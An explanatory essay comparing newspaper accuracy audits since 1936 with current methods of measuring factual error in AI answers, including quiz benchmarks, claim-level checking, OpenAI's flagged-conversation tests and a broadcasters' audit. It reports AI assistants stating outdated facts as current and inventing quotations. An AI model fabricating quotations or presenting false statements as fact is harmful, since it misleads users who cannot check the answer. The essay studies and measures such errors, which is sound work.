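# What newspaper accuracy audits teach about measuring factual error in AI answers

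## How newspaper accuracy audits work and what they found

In a newspaper accuracy audit, researchers collect published news stories, send each one to a person who appears in it, and ask what the newspaper got wrong. Mitchell Charnley, a journalism professor at the University of Minnesota, published the first in 1936. Later researchers, most of them American, have used similar methods, and people in the stories have continued to find errors in roughly half of them. Newspapers correct very few of these errors.

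AI models also get facts wrong when they answer questions, and their developers and critics want to know how often. Testing this is difficult because someone has to decide which statements are wrong without a complete record of the truth. Charnley had the same difficulty with his clippings.

Around 1980, the journalism researchers Kocher and Shaw proposed checking newspaper stories against official records that the researcher had chosen in advance. But most of what a story reports has no official record, as Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl point out in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (2012). For example, a city council keeps minutes of its votes, but not of what a councillor tells a reporter afterwards, so a researcher needs a witness to check that conversation.

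Because accuracy audits rely on witnesses, they measure whether a report agrees with what the people involved perceived. This is one of several meanings of accuracy that *Accuracy in Journalism* (Porlezza, 2019), a review of the field, takes from the media scholar Denis McQuail. Others are agreement with independent records and consistency within the report. The researchers who run audits assume that agreement with the people involved is a decent stand-in for agreement with the facts.

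### The basic terms

The witness in an accuracy audit is the news source: a person or organisation that a story names and that took part in the events or knows about them. (In everyday speech a "news source" is often the newspaper or website itself. Audit researchers do not use the phrase that way.)

An objective error is a mistake that someone can check against a fact, such as a wrong name, date, number or place. A subjective error is a statement or omission that the person judging the story finds misleading even though each fact may be right, for instance because the story leaves out context or overemphasizes a side issue. Fred Berry introduced this distinction in a 1967 audit of three dailies in the San Francisco Bay Area, and later audits used it too.

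Tillinghast (1982), in *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies*, gives examples from two San Jose papers. One story misspelled the name Amir as "Arim", another reported a $2.5 million loss as $250,000, and a third dated a 1953 strike to 1945. These were objective errors, and the reporters admitted them. In another case, a judge's injunction had forced a city to lift its ban on some fireworks. The judge agreed that the article was factually accurate and the quotations correct, but objected that its tone suggested indifference to the fire hazard. This complaint was subjective, because no record could settle it. Researchers still disagree about where to draw the line between objective and subjective errors, most often over misquotation.

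A factuality evaluation tests how often an AI model's statements are true or supported by evidence. A claim is one checkable statement within an answer or a news story, so "the bridge opened in 1932 and has six lanes" contains two claims. A grader is the person or AI model that decides whether a claim or an answer is right. Graders often work from a reference answer, which the evaluation treats as correct. If the reference answer for the bridge's opening year is 1934, a grader marks 1932 wrong, even if the bridge did open in 1932.

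The two vocabularies only partly match. In an accuracy audit, the news source acts as the grader, checking the story against what they know and remember instead of a reference answer. The source has first-hand knowledge of the events, which a grader in an AI evaluation seldom has, because an answer about chemistry or medieval history concerns nobody who could fill in a questionnaire. But the source also has a stake in how the story reads. A grader with a reference answer usually has no such stake, but can mark only what the reference answer covers.

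### Inside the largest audit

Scott Maier of the University of Oregon and Philip Meyer ran the largest audit as part of a wider study of newspaper quality and profitability. Their project's *Status Report* (2004) lists surveys completed for 22 newspapers in 20 cities by April of that year. The figures that other researchers cite most come from Maier's 2005 article on 14 of those papers, including the Miami Herald, the Detroit Free Press and the Aberdeen American News. To compare accuracy with trust, Maier and Meyer chose places where the Knight Foundation, which paid for the audit, had already surveyed local people's trust in their newspaper, so the papers were not a random sample.

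According to Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007), researchers clipped every locally produced story with a byline from the front, metro, business and lifestyle sections until they had 400. They left out sports, columns, reviews and editorials. Slate magazine reports that, for ten of the papers, they started on an arbitrary date. The sample therefore contained no wire-agency copy and little of the foreign and national news that many readers have in mind when they call a newspaper inaccurate.

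For each story, the researchers then chose as judge the first person in the article who had first-hand knowledge of the event, as a witness or a participant. Because the rule was fixed, they could not choose the angriest or most obliging person in the story. But the judge may not be able to check every fact. In a story about a school closure, for example, the judge may know exactly what happened at the meeting but nothing about the budget figures.

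The researchers found these people through web searches and, where an address was missing or wrong, through telephone calls and e-mails. They mailed nothing until they had collected all 400 stories, because reporters who heard about the audit might have taken more care than usual.

The four-page questionnaire took sources through the established types of objective and subjective error and had them rate the seriousness of each error from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). The list of types had grown over decades. Tillinghast counts 14 standard categories by 1982: omissions, underemphasis, overemphasis, misquotes, faulty headlines, spellings, names, ages, other numbers, titles, addresses, other locations, times, and dates. An open question at the end asked sources who had not sought a correction why they hadn't.

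The researchers sent an e-mail invitation, a reminder postcard and as many as three mailed questionnaires for people who did not answer. They received judgments on 3,287 of 4,800 stories, or 68.5 percent (Porlezza and colleagues report 68.0).

The total of 4,800 stories in the American sample matches the figure in Newswatch of 400 stories per market. Two of the 14 papers are from Detroit and two are from Philadelphia, so if each city counts as one market, there are 12 markets and 4,800 stories. Porlezza and colleagues instead report 400 stories per newspaper, which would make 5,600.

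A story counted as erroneous if its source marked at least one error in it, and 61 percent of the stories met that standard. Sources found objective errors in 48 percent and subjective errors in 46.5 percent, so about a third of all stories had both. The share of stories with an objective error ranged from 42 percent at the best newspaper to 57 percent at the worst. Sources rated the errors as mostly mild, with a mean severity of 2.8 out of 7.

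That last number matters as much as the 61 percent, which counts every story with an error equally. A story with a wrong job title that the source rated a 2 adds as much to the total as a story that reversed a source's words. On its own, the 61 percent can therefore make the press seem too unreliable to trust for anything.

### The audits from 1936 to 2005

Charnley studied newspaper accuracy because people kept saying that newspapers are always wrong, and nobody had checked. He clipped 1,000 stories from three Minneapolis dailies and mailed them to people named in the stories. They most often reported errors in meaning, followed by errors in names and titles. They also told him that many of the errors had already appeared in earlier stories.

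Charles Brown tried the method on Oklahoma weeklies in 1965, and Berry used it on the Bay Area dailies in 1967. William Blankenburg compared a paper in rural Oregon with one in suburban California. *Newspaper Accuracy* (Marshall, 1975), a master's thesis at the University of Arizona, reports an audit of two competing papers in Tucson. *Newspaper Errors* (Tillinghast, 1982) covers an audit in San Jose, where sources returned 270 of 496 articles and marked 246 mistakes, most of which the paper's reporters disputed. Maier audited the Raleigh News & Observer before working with Meyer on the large study.

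Jonathan Stray, in an essay on measuring the accuracy of news, reproduces the table in which Maier lined these audits up in 2005. It has one year for each audit, and that year is sometimes the year of the fieldwork and sometimes the year of publication. Separating the two gives this:

| Investigator | Newspapers | Fieldwork | Published | Stories judged | Errors per story | Stories with an error |
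|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnley | 3 Minneapolis dailies | — | 1936 | 591 | 0.77 | 46% |
| Brown | 42 Oklahoma weeklies | — | 1965 | 143 | 0.86 | 41% |
| Berry | 3 Bay Area dailies | — | 1967 | 270 | 1.52 | 54% |
| Blankenburg | 2 West Coast dailies | 1967–68 | 1970 | 332 | 1.17 | 60% |
| Marshall | 2 Tucson papers | probably 1974 | 1975 (thesis), 1977 (article) | 267 | 1.12 | 52% |
| Tillinghast | 2 San Jose dailies | 1980 | 1982 | 270 | 0.91 | 47% |
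| Maier | Raleigh News & Observer | 1999 | 2002 | 286 | 1.13 | 55% or 59% |
| Maier (with Meyer) | 14 US dailies | finished by April 2004 | 2005 | 3,287 | 1.36 | 61% |

Most of these audits are small. With 143 stories, chance can move a percentage by about eight points in either direction. Berry's 54 percent and Tillinghast's 47 percent each come from 270 stories, so the gap between them could easily be due to chance. With 3,287 stories, the margin is less than two points. These margins don't account for sources who never replied or for differences between newspapers, so the real uncertainty is larger. The figures in the last column are therefore not reliable evidence of a trend.

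Secondary accounts of the audits also give conflicting numbers, partly because they mix up stories sent out and stories judged. Charnley mailed 1,000 stories, but the table in Porlezza's review lists 591, the number judged. The review gives Brown's sample as 200 stories in its text and 143 in its table, probably because 200 were sent out and 143 came back. For Maier's audit, the same table lists 4,800, the number sent. American Journalism Review gives a stranger account, in which 4,800 sources judged 400 stories.

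The 59 percent figure causes more confusion because it belongs to two different studies. One is the complete audit of 22 newspapers, for which Maier, writing in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, gives an error rate of over 59 percent, compared with 61 percent for the 14 papers in the 2005 article. Stray gives 59 percent for the 14 papers, a few paragraphs above a table that lists 61 percent. Poynter (2012) also gives "just over 59 percent" for the largest American study, which it dates to 2007.

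The other 59 percent figure is for the Raleigh *News & Observer*. It appears in the title of Maier's 2002 article on the newspaper and again in *Newspaper Errors* (Solomon, 2002), a radio report for which Maier gave an interview. A table Maier published three years later gives 55 percent for the same newspaper, and none of these accounts explains the difference. If only one figure is used for Raleigh, the original article's 59 percent is probably the better choice.

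### Switzerland and Italy

Until 2008 almost all of this evidence was American. That year Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl applied the method to five regional dailies in Switzerland and five in Italy, with 200 stories from each. They followed the American design as closely as they could, but they used a six-page questionnaire, relied on e-mail wherever possible, sent one fewer reminder, and surveyed no source twice.

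Porlezza and colleagues received replies from sources about 504 of 1,000 stories in Switzerland. In Italy, only 5 percent of the sources named in one Sicilian paper replied. Even after replacing a second southern paper with a northern one, the researchers received only 154 replies out of 1,000. They call the Italian results exploratory, which seems right. Sources found objective errors in 52 percent of the Italian stories they assessed, but the 846 missing replies could change that figure substantially.

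Swiss sources found objective errors in 60 percent of stories, against 48 percent in the United States, and subjective errors in 55.5 percent against 46.5. These are the types they marked most often, together with a few rarer ones:

| Error | US stories | Swiss stories | US severity | Swiss severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential information missing | 27.9% | 34.5% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Quotes distorted | 21.3% | 28.0% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
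| Headline wrong | 14.7% | 26.6% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Misquoted | 21.0% | 26.5% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Story sensationalised | 18.3% | 21.0% | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Numbers misleading | 12.7% | 14.3% | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Misspelling | 10.0% | 12.9% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Numbers wrong | 12.9% | 12.4% | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Job title wrong | 8.5% | 11.6% | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Name wrong | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Address wrong | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.3 | 3.1 |

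The simple mistakes people tend to think of as factual errors were fairly rare. Fewer than 3 percent of stories in either Switzerland or the United States had a wrong address, and about as few had a wrong date. Missing information and inaccurate quotations were the main problems. Yet sources rated some of the rare mistakes as the most severe, with Swiss sources ranking wrong names first and American sources ranking wrong addresses first.

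In the American column, the shares for all 16 error types on the questionnaire add up to about 1.7 types per story, but the historical table lists only 1.36 errors per story for the same audit. A story cannot contain more types of error than errors, so the two tables must count differently, perhaps because one merges overlapping complaints such as "misquoted" and "quotes distorted". The share of stories with at least one error is the safer figure to use.

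The gap between the Swiss error rate of 60 percent and the American rate of 48 percent is too large for sampling chance, but different people judged the stories in each country. Swiss sources rated the errors as milder on average (2.5 against 2.8) and trusted their newspapers more (5.5 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale). Porlezza and colleagues suggest that Swiss sources may have been less willing to overlook small errors. They also mention a difference in editing, since at least two full-time editors traditionally read an American story before it appeared, while European reporters tended to read each other's work. The audit can't show how much of the gap comes from less careful newspapers and how much from stricter sources. An AI evaluation that used different graders for different models would have the same problem.

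Sources also used the questionnaire to explain why they thought the errors had happened. In both countries the most common explanation, given for about a quarter of the stories with errors, was that the reporter had not understood the subject. Deadline pressure came next. Hardly anyone (0.9 percent in the United States, 1.7 percent in Switzerland) said that the source had supplied wrong information. This is probably because people seldom blame themselves when asked about someone else's mistakes, though sources may really be that reliable.

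Porlezza's later review lists 60 percent for the Swiss study and 61 percent for Maier's in the same column of a table, but the figures are not directly comparable because the Swiss one covers only objective errors and Maier's covers errors of either type. The table also gives 54 percent for Ireland, from a 2009 study in which researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found 25 free of error. In a separate survey for that study, the researchers asked news sources about their stories, and only 3.4 percent of the 134 who replied rated the errors they found as serious or very serious.

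### Errors and credibility

Maier and Meyer had tested whether errors reduce a newspaper's credibility, and the Swiss study repeated the test. Sources rated how fair, accurate, unbiased, trustworthy, non-sensational and factual the newspaper was. They also rated the credibility of the story and their willingness to act as a source again. The researchers then computed correlations between errors and these ratings, where 0 means no relation and −1 means that credibility falls in a straight line as errors rise.

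| Measure of error | Story credibility, US | Story credibility, Swiss | Newspaper credibility, US | Newspaper credibility, Swiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objective errors | −0.449 | −0.230 | −0.236 | −0.167 |
| Number of all errors | −0.581 | −0.310 | −0.326 | −0.237 |
| Mean severity of objective errors | −0.463 | −0.393 | −0.305 | −0.349 |
| Mean severity of subjective errors | −0.615 | −0.493 | −0.412 | −0.478 |

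In both countries, subjective errors were more strongly associated with lower credibility than objective errors were, as the two severity rows show. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. In the American data, the severity of subjective errors shares about 38 percent of its variation with story credibility, and the severity of objective errors shares about 21 percent. The table has no separate row for the number of subjective errors, but adding them to the objective errors strengthens the correlation in every column.

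Willingness to serve as a source again fell much less. In the United States, it correlated at −0.313 with the severity of subjective errors. In Switzerland, the correlation was −0.153, close to the −0.148 for objective errors. Most sources who had just listed a newspaper's mistakes were willing to talk to it again, and more than half of the Swiss sources said they were eager to.

The design cannot establish that distortion destroys trust and typos do not, because the same person marked the errors and rated the credibility on the same form. The influence may run the other way, since someone who already dislikes a newspaper will find more of its stories slanted. Blankenburg had seen something close to this in the 1960s, when sources who knew the reporter personally were less critical of the story. Part of the correlation with newspaper credibility is also built into the questions. "Story sensationalised"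 is one of the subjective errors and "non-sensational" is one of the six qualities, so a source who ticks the first is unlikely to give full marks for the second.

Even so, the result counts against a factuality evaluation that checks only names, dates and numbers. In the newspaper data, the complaints such a test would miss are about as common as those it would catch, and the people affected held them against the newspaper at least as much. It is harder to say whether readers of AI answers would react the same way, because the sources in an audit knew what the story had left out, while someone who asks a model about an unfamiliar subject generally doesn't know what is missing. That person may keep trusting an answer that someone who knows the subject would reject.

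### Beyond the daily newspaper

The audits in the table provide little evidence about other media or recent years. Researchers have used Charnley's method on science reporting, news magazines, and radio and television newscasts, but only in scattered single studies. NewsLab's *They identified someone else with my name on the screen* reports that sources in one American television market found the facts in individual stories relatively accurate but were much more critical of overall accuracy. This resembles the pattern in newspapers, where the people in a story can consider it wrong even when its names and dates are correct.

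The table of main studies in Porlezza's 2019 review lists no audit after the Swiss and Italian one, and no other audit in it comes close in size to Maier and Meyer's. A later study of online news, by Beede and Mulnix in 2017, found spelling and grammar error rates of roughly 10 to 15 percent across outlets, with Fox News lowest at 5 percent, according to NewsLab's summary. Their method doesn't require contacting news sources, so it is much easier to repeat than an accuracy audit. But it cannot detect a false statement written in good English, which is the kind of error that matters most in AI answers.

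## How factual error in AI answers is measured now

Most AI answers have no news source who can judge them, so testers check them in other ways. Many write short questions and settle the right answers in advance. Others break long answers into claims and look up each one. OpenAI tests its models on conversations in which users complained of mistakes, and in 2025 a group of broadcasters had journalists check answers about the news by hand.

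These methods produce very different rates of hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. In the autumn of 2026, the published rates for OpenAI's top models ranged from about 4 percent to 59 percent. Both figures can be right, because the testers were counting different things.

### Short questions with one right answer

The cheapest method is to quiz a model on questions with short, fixed answers and have a second model compare its answers with the reference answers. OpenAI's 2024 test SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions, became an industry standard. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced it, explains that the answers are short because a long answer can contain dozens of claims, and checking an arbitrary claim is hard. It remained an open question whether a model that does well on short answers also does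 well on long ones.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) report that SimpleQA contained wrong reference answers and a great deal of repetition, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They kept only one question per source document, removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, and corrected or dropped questions on which sources disagreed. They also dropped 809 questions for a reason unrelated to accuracy, which was that the websites holding the answers had restricted how AI developers use their content. Finally, they discarded questions that three leading models all got right, to keep the test difficult. The remaining 1,000 questions are obscure; one asks how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season.

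Models have to answer from memory. With web search they get nearly every question right, so a low score is little evidence of how accurate a chatbot is when it looks things up.

The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Numerical answers have an accepted range. If the reference answer is 8,282 United Nations volunteers, any number from 8,199 to 8,365 is marked correct. Abstentions are marked "not attempted", including "I don't know" and answers that list several candidates without choosing one. A hedged answer such as "I'm not sure, but I think it was James" counts as an attempt, so it is marked incorrect if James is wrong.

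The final score combines two shares. If *A* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *B* is the share of attempted questions answered correctly, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either share is low. A model that attempts only one question and gets it right has a perfect *B*, but its *A* and its score are both close to zero.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a newer quiz from the testing company Artificial Analysis, treats abstentions more generously. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated system drafts the questions from authoritative publications and filters out those that are ambiguous or too easy. The model being tested has no web access and is told to answer only if it is confident.

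The grader, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, has four grades to choose from. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. A model that says it would need to check a table has not attempted the question. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* standing for the number of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining answers, the main score is

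$$\text{Net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

A wrong answer therefore loses as many points as a right one gains, and an abstention loses none. A model that refused every question would score 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have put it fourth of the 36 models in the first round, although no real model came close to refusing everything.

The choice between the two scores can change the ranking. The table below shows four models from Haas and colleagues' September 2025 results. The last column, added here, scores the same answers by the AA-Omniscience rule.

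| Model | Correct, of all questions | Correct, of those attempted | Abstained | F1 | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 55.9% | 1.1% | 55.6 | +11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 53.8% | 5.4% | 52.3 | +7.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 40.1% | 0.7% | 39.9 | −19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 54.1% | 64.5% | 28.3 | +2.9 |

When Claude Opus 4 answered, it was right about as often as GPT-5. But it abstained on almost two thirds of the questions, so its F1 score is far below that of GPT-4.1, which almost always guessed and was usually wrong. Subtracting wrong answers puts Claude Opus 4 ahead of GPT-4.1. Someone who wants a fact for a crossword might reasonably prefer GPT-4.1, but Claude Opus 4 looks like the better choice for a legal filing.

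All four models are now old, but AA-Omniscience has more recent scores. In November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44, according to an earlier copy of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon led the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. That ranking predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Models do about equally well on the published and unpublished questions, so there is little sign that they have memorised the published ones.

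Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 percent of the questions correctly, the most of any model on that list. Its net score of 46 implies that it got another 22 percent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply roughly 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. Gemini ranked first because it gave fewer wrong answers, even though it also gave fewer correct ones.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

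$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, which also include those it abstained on or got partly right. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other ten wrong therefore has a rate of 100 percent. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The same article ranks Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2, for the share of questions answered correctly. If Astra answered two thirds of the questions correctly, a rate of 59 percent would mean that it was wrong on about 20 percent of all the questions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the v1.1 leaderboard, at 4 percent.

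### Long answers

People usually ask chatbots for explanations and summaries rather than a single number, and these answers can mix true and false statements. Sewon Min and colleagues developed FActScore in 2023 to measure accuracy in such answers. They had models write short biographies, split each biography into single-fact statements, and at first had human annotators check every statement against Wikipedia. The score was the share of statements that Wikipedia supported. The team then built an automated version.

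Wikipedia has no article on most subjects that people ask about, so SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, checks claims against Google Search results instead. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. In "he moved there in 1932", for example, it replaces "he" and "there" with the names of the man and the town. The model then drops claims that are irrelevant to the question, runs several searches on each remaining claim, and decides whether the results support it. Wei and colleagues also gave credit for the number of supported facts, up to a chosen limit, because otherwise a model could have gotten a perfect score with one safe sentence.

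FActScore and SAFE both treat the claim as the basic unit. Google's later test suite does not. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, combine four tests and average the results:

| Part of FACTS | What the model receives | What the grader looks for | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | A document and a request, such as a summary | Support in the document for every claim | 74.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
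| Multimodal | An image and a question | The essential facts, and no contradictions | 46.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Parametric | A short question, with no web access | A match with the reference answer | 76.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Search | A short question and a search engine | A match with the reference answer | 83.8 (Gemini 3 Pro) |

Only the Grounding part is mainly about long written answers. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each check the whole answer against the document, and a single unsupported claim means the whole answer is counted as inaccurate. The same two models then reject evasive answers. For example, if asked why a company's revenue fell, the model being tested might reply that the company "faced challenges", which the document supports but which doesn't explain the fall.

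Neither judge searches the web. They count a true statement as an error if it is missing from the document, and they pass a false one that the model copied from the document. Grounding therefore measures faithfulness to a text. That is the right measure for someone summarising a contract, but it doesn't show whether the contract's own figures are correct.

The Multimodal part comes closer to measuring what news sources complained about, because it penalises omissions. Human annotators list the facts that a good answer must contain, and an answer fails if it leaves out too many of them or contradicts any of them. In one example, a model's description of a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it gave the artist's signature the wrong colour and position.

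Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, an average of 68.8, but accuracy could vary widely between types of question. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, got 73.2 percent of the search questions right but only 30.6 percent of those it had to answer from memory. These results are from December 2025, before the current generation of models.

Some newer tests also score a piece of work as a whole. Artificial Analysis now runs one with Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, on 120 unpublished legal tasks. Three judges mark each document against a list of requirements and check it against the source files. A document that meets every requirement but contains one material hallucination gets no credit. A document with only a trivial error can still pass, which the Grounding rule does not allow.

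### Conversations that users complained about

Quiz questions and set tasks may look nothing like what people type into a chatbot. Developers have records of the real conversations, and OpenAI uses some of them to test new models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model in April, describes one such test. OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, removed identifying details, and measured how often the new model hallucinated on them. Because earlier models had already failed on these conversations, the results exaggerate how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that the conversations are not a representative sample.

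OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, and that its answers were 3 percent less likely to contain an error. OpenAI attributes the gap between the two figures to the new model making more claims per answer. The first figure is hard to interpret. Taken literally, it means at most 81 percent of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since a 23 percent increase on anything higher would exceed 100 percent. OpenAI may instead mean that the number of wrong claims fell by 23 percent, which would be a much smaller improvement.

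OpenAI describes the test in two short paragraphs and does not say who or what did the grading. For GPT-5, in August 2025, it used a language model with web access to look for errors, and it may have done the same here. Removing personal details can also distort the results. In a separate test on ordinary conversations, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspects that the removal caused some false alarms.

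OpenAI has kept the test. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026) each have a section on cases that users flagged.

Outsiders cannot repeat tests like these because they don't have the conversations, so the published numbers are hard to question, even when they change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of OpenAI's announcement to track the launch of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent for Astra and 12.2 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours it changed the figures to 2 percent and 9.4 percent, and by the next day it had restored the originals. The change temporarily increased Astra's advantage from about threefold to almost fivefold. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. That is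 plausible, but two points is about half of Astra's original 4.2 percent rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the system card does not give the number of test items.

### Audits by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC have come closest to a newspaper audit of AI answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries checked answers in 14 languages. The BBC had run its own smaller study earlier that year.

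The organisers drew up 30 core questions from searches that audiences had made, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They preferred questions on which most of the broadcasters had published something, and did not consider how hard a question was. Because they had to agree on the questions well in advance, few were about stories still breaking when the assistants answered.

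Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, starting a new chat every time. Each question began with a request to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI companies from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had better access to good reporting than usual.

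The Finnish broadcaster Yle took part in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of answers, with 2,760 possible answers to the core questions. Some assistants refused to answer, some answers failed to generate and some journalists fell ill, which left 2,709. Another 353 answers came from optional questions on local news. The EBU announced that the study covered more than 3,000 answers, including the local ones, but the main percentages are based on the 2,709 core answers.

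In all, 271 journalists did the judging, without knowing which assistant had produced an answer. They rated each one on five criteria:

- accuracy, with a separate question about direct quotations
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims
- whether the answer separates opinion from fact
- editorialisation, where the assistant adds a point of view that is not in the broadcaster's report
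- context, meaning whether a reader who is not an expert would get a complete picture.

The journalists rated each criterion as no issues, some issues, significant issues or don't know. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists had to judge each answer by the facts as they stood on the day it was given, so that later developments would not count against the assistant.

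All the journalists received a briefing with examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues. A team at each broadcaster then checked that every significant issue had evidence and was in the right category, and the central team checked them again. This procedure is better at removing false alarms than at finding missed errors, because the teams did not recheck every answer that a journalist had passed.

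The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81 percent. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31 percent), followed by accuracy (20 percent) and context (14 percent). The table gives the share of answers with a significant issue for each assistant. The EBU published the first two rows as percentages, and the other three are calculated from the counts in its appendix.

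| Significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| Accuracy, leaving out quotations | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Gemini supplied a quarter of the answers and 57 percent of the significant sourcing failures. Without Gemini, the share of answers with significant sourcing failures falls from 31 to 18 percent, and the headline figure falls from 45 to about 34 percent. A third is still a lot, but the 45 percent combines results from several assistants, while people ask one at a time.

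The criterion is also broad, because an answer with no direct link to a source counts as a significant sourcing failure even if every statement in it is true. On accuracy alone, leaving out quotations, Gemini had the lowest rate of significant problems of the four. Reading the 76 percent as the share of Gemini's answers that were false would overstate that share by a factor of about five.

Many of the accuracy problems came from outdated information. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Copilot also told a user worried about bird flu that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity invented quotations in an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. Of the answers with direct quotations, 12 percent had a significant problem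 with them.

The rate of significant issues varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found such issues in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 40 percent of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, a figure that had kept changing. People evidently ask the Orbán question, but a quiz like SimpleQA Verified cannot include it because it has no reference answer.

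Assistants refused only 17 of the 3,113 core and local questions. AA-Omniscience tells models to abstain when in doubt, but these questions came with no such instruction, so the study shows how the assistants behave without being told to abstain.

According to the journalists, checking a single answer this way could take several hours. The results already describe old products, because ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o at the time and Gemini on 2.5 Flash.

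The broadcasters were in a similar position to the news sources in a newspaper audit, because they checked whether an assistant that had drawn on their work represented it fairly. They also had a stake in the outcome, since the EBU wants AI companies to give its members more control over their content. But a journalist in Helsinki, for example, had no first-hand knowledge of the earthquake in Myanmar. The journalists mostly compared answers with published reporting, which has errors of its own.

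| Method | Material | Judge | Standard | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper accuracy audit | Published news stories | A person named in the story | What that person knows and remembers | Story, or single error |
| Short questions (SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience) | Brief answers from memory | One AI model | One reference answer | Question |
| Long answers, by claim (FActScore, SAFE) | Biographies and explanations | Human annotators or an AI model | Wikipedia or search results | Claim |
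| Long answers, as a whole (FACTS Grounding) | Summaries and other answers about a document | Two AI models | The document | Answer |
| Flagged conversations (OpenAI) | New answers in conversations that drew complaints | Not stated for GPT-5.5; an AI model for GPT-5 | Not stated for GPT-5.5; the web for GPT-5 | Claim and answer |
| Journalists' audit (EBU and BBC) | Answers to questions about the news | Journalists at 22 broadcasters | Cited sources and the facts on the day | Answer, on each of five criteria |

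## Deciding what counts as an error

In the largest newspaper audit, counting subjective errors as well as objective ones raised the share of faulty stories from 48 to 61 percent. That 13-point increase was almost as large as the 15-point gap in objective errors between the best and worst of the 14 newspapers. People who test AI answers must also decide which errors to count, and they usually do so before seeing any answers.

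### Berry's line and the cases that straddle it

In 1967, Fred Berry divided errors into objective and subjective. He classed omissions, overemphasis, underemphasis and faulty headlines as subjective. He classed misquotations, misspellings, and wrong times, dates, addresses, titles and numbers as objective. By this rule, four of the 14 categories on the later standard checklist are subjective and ten are objective.

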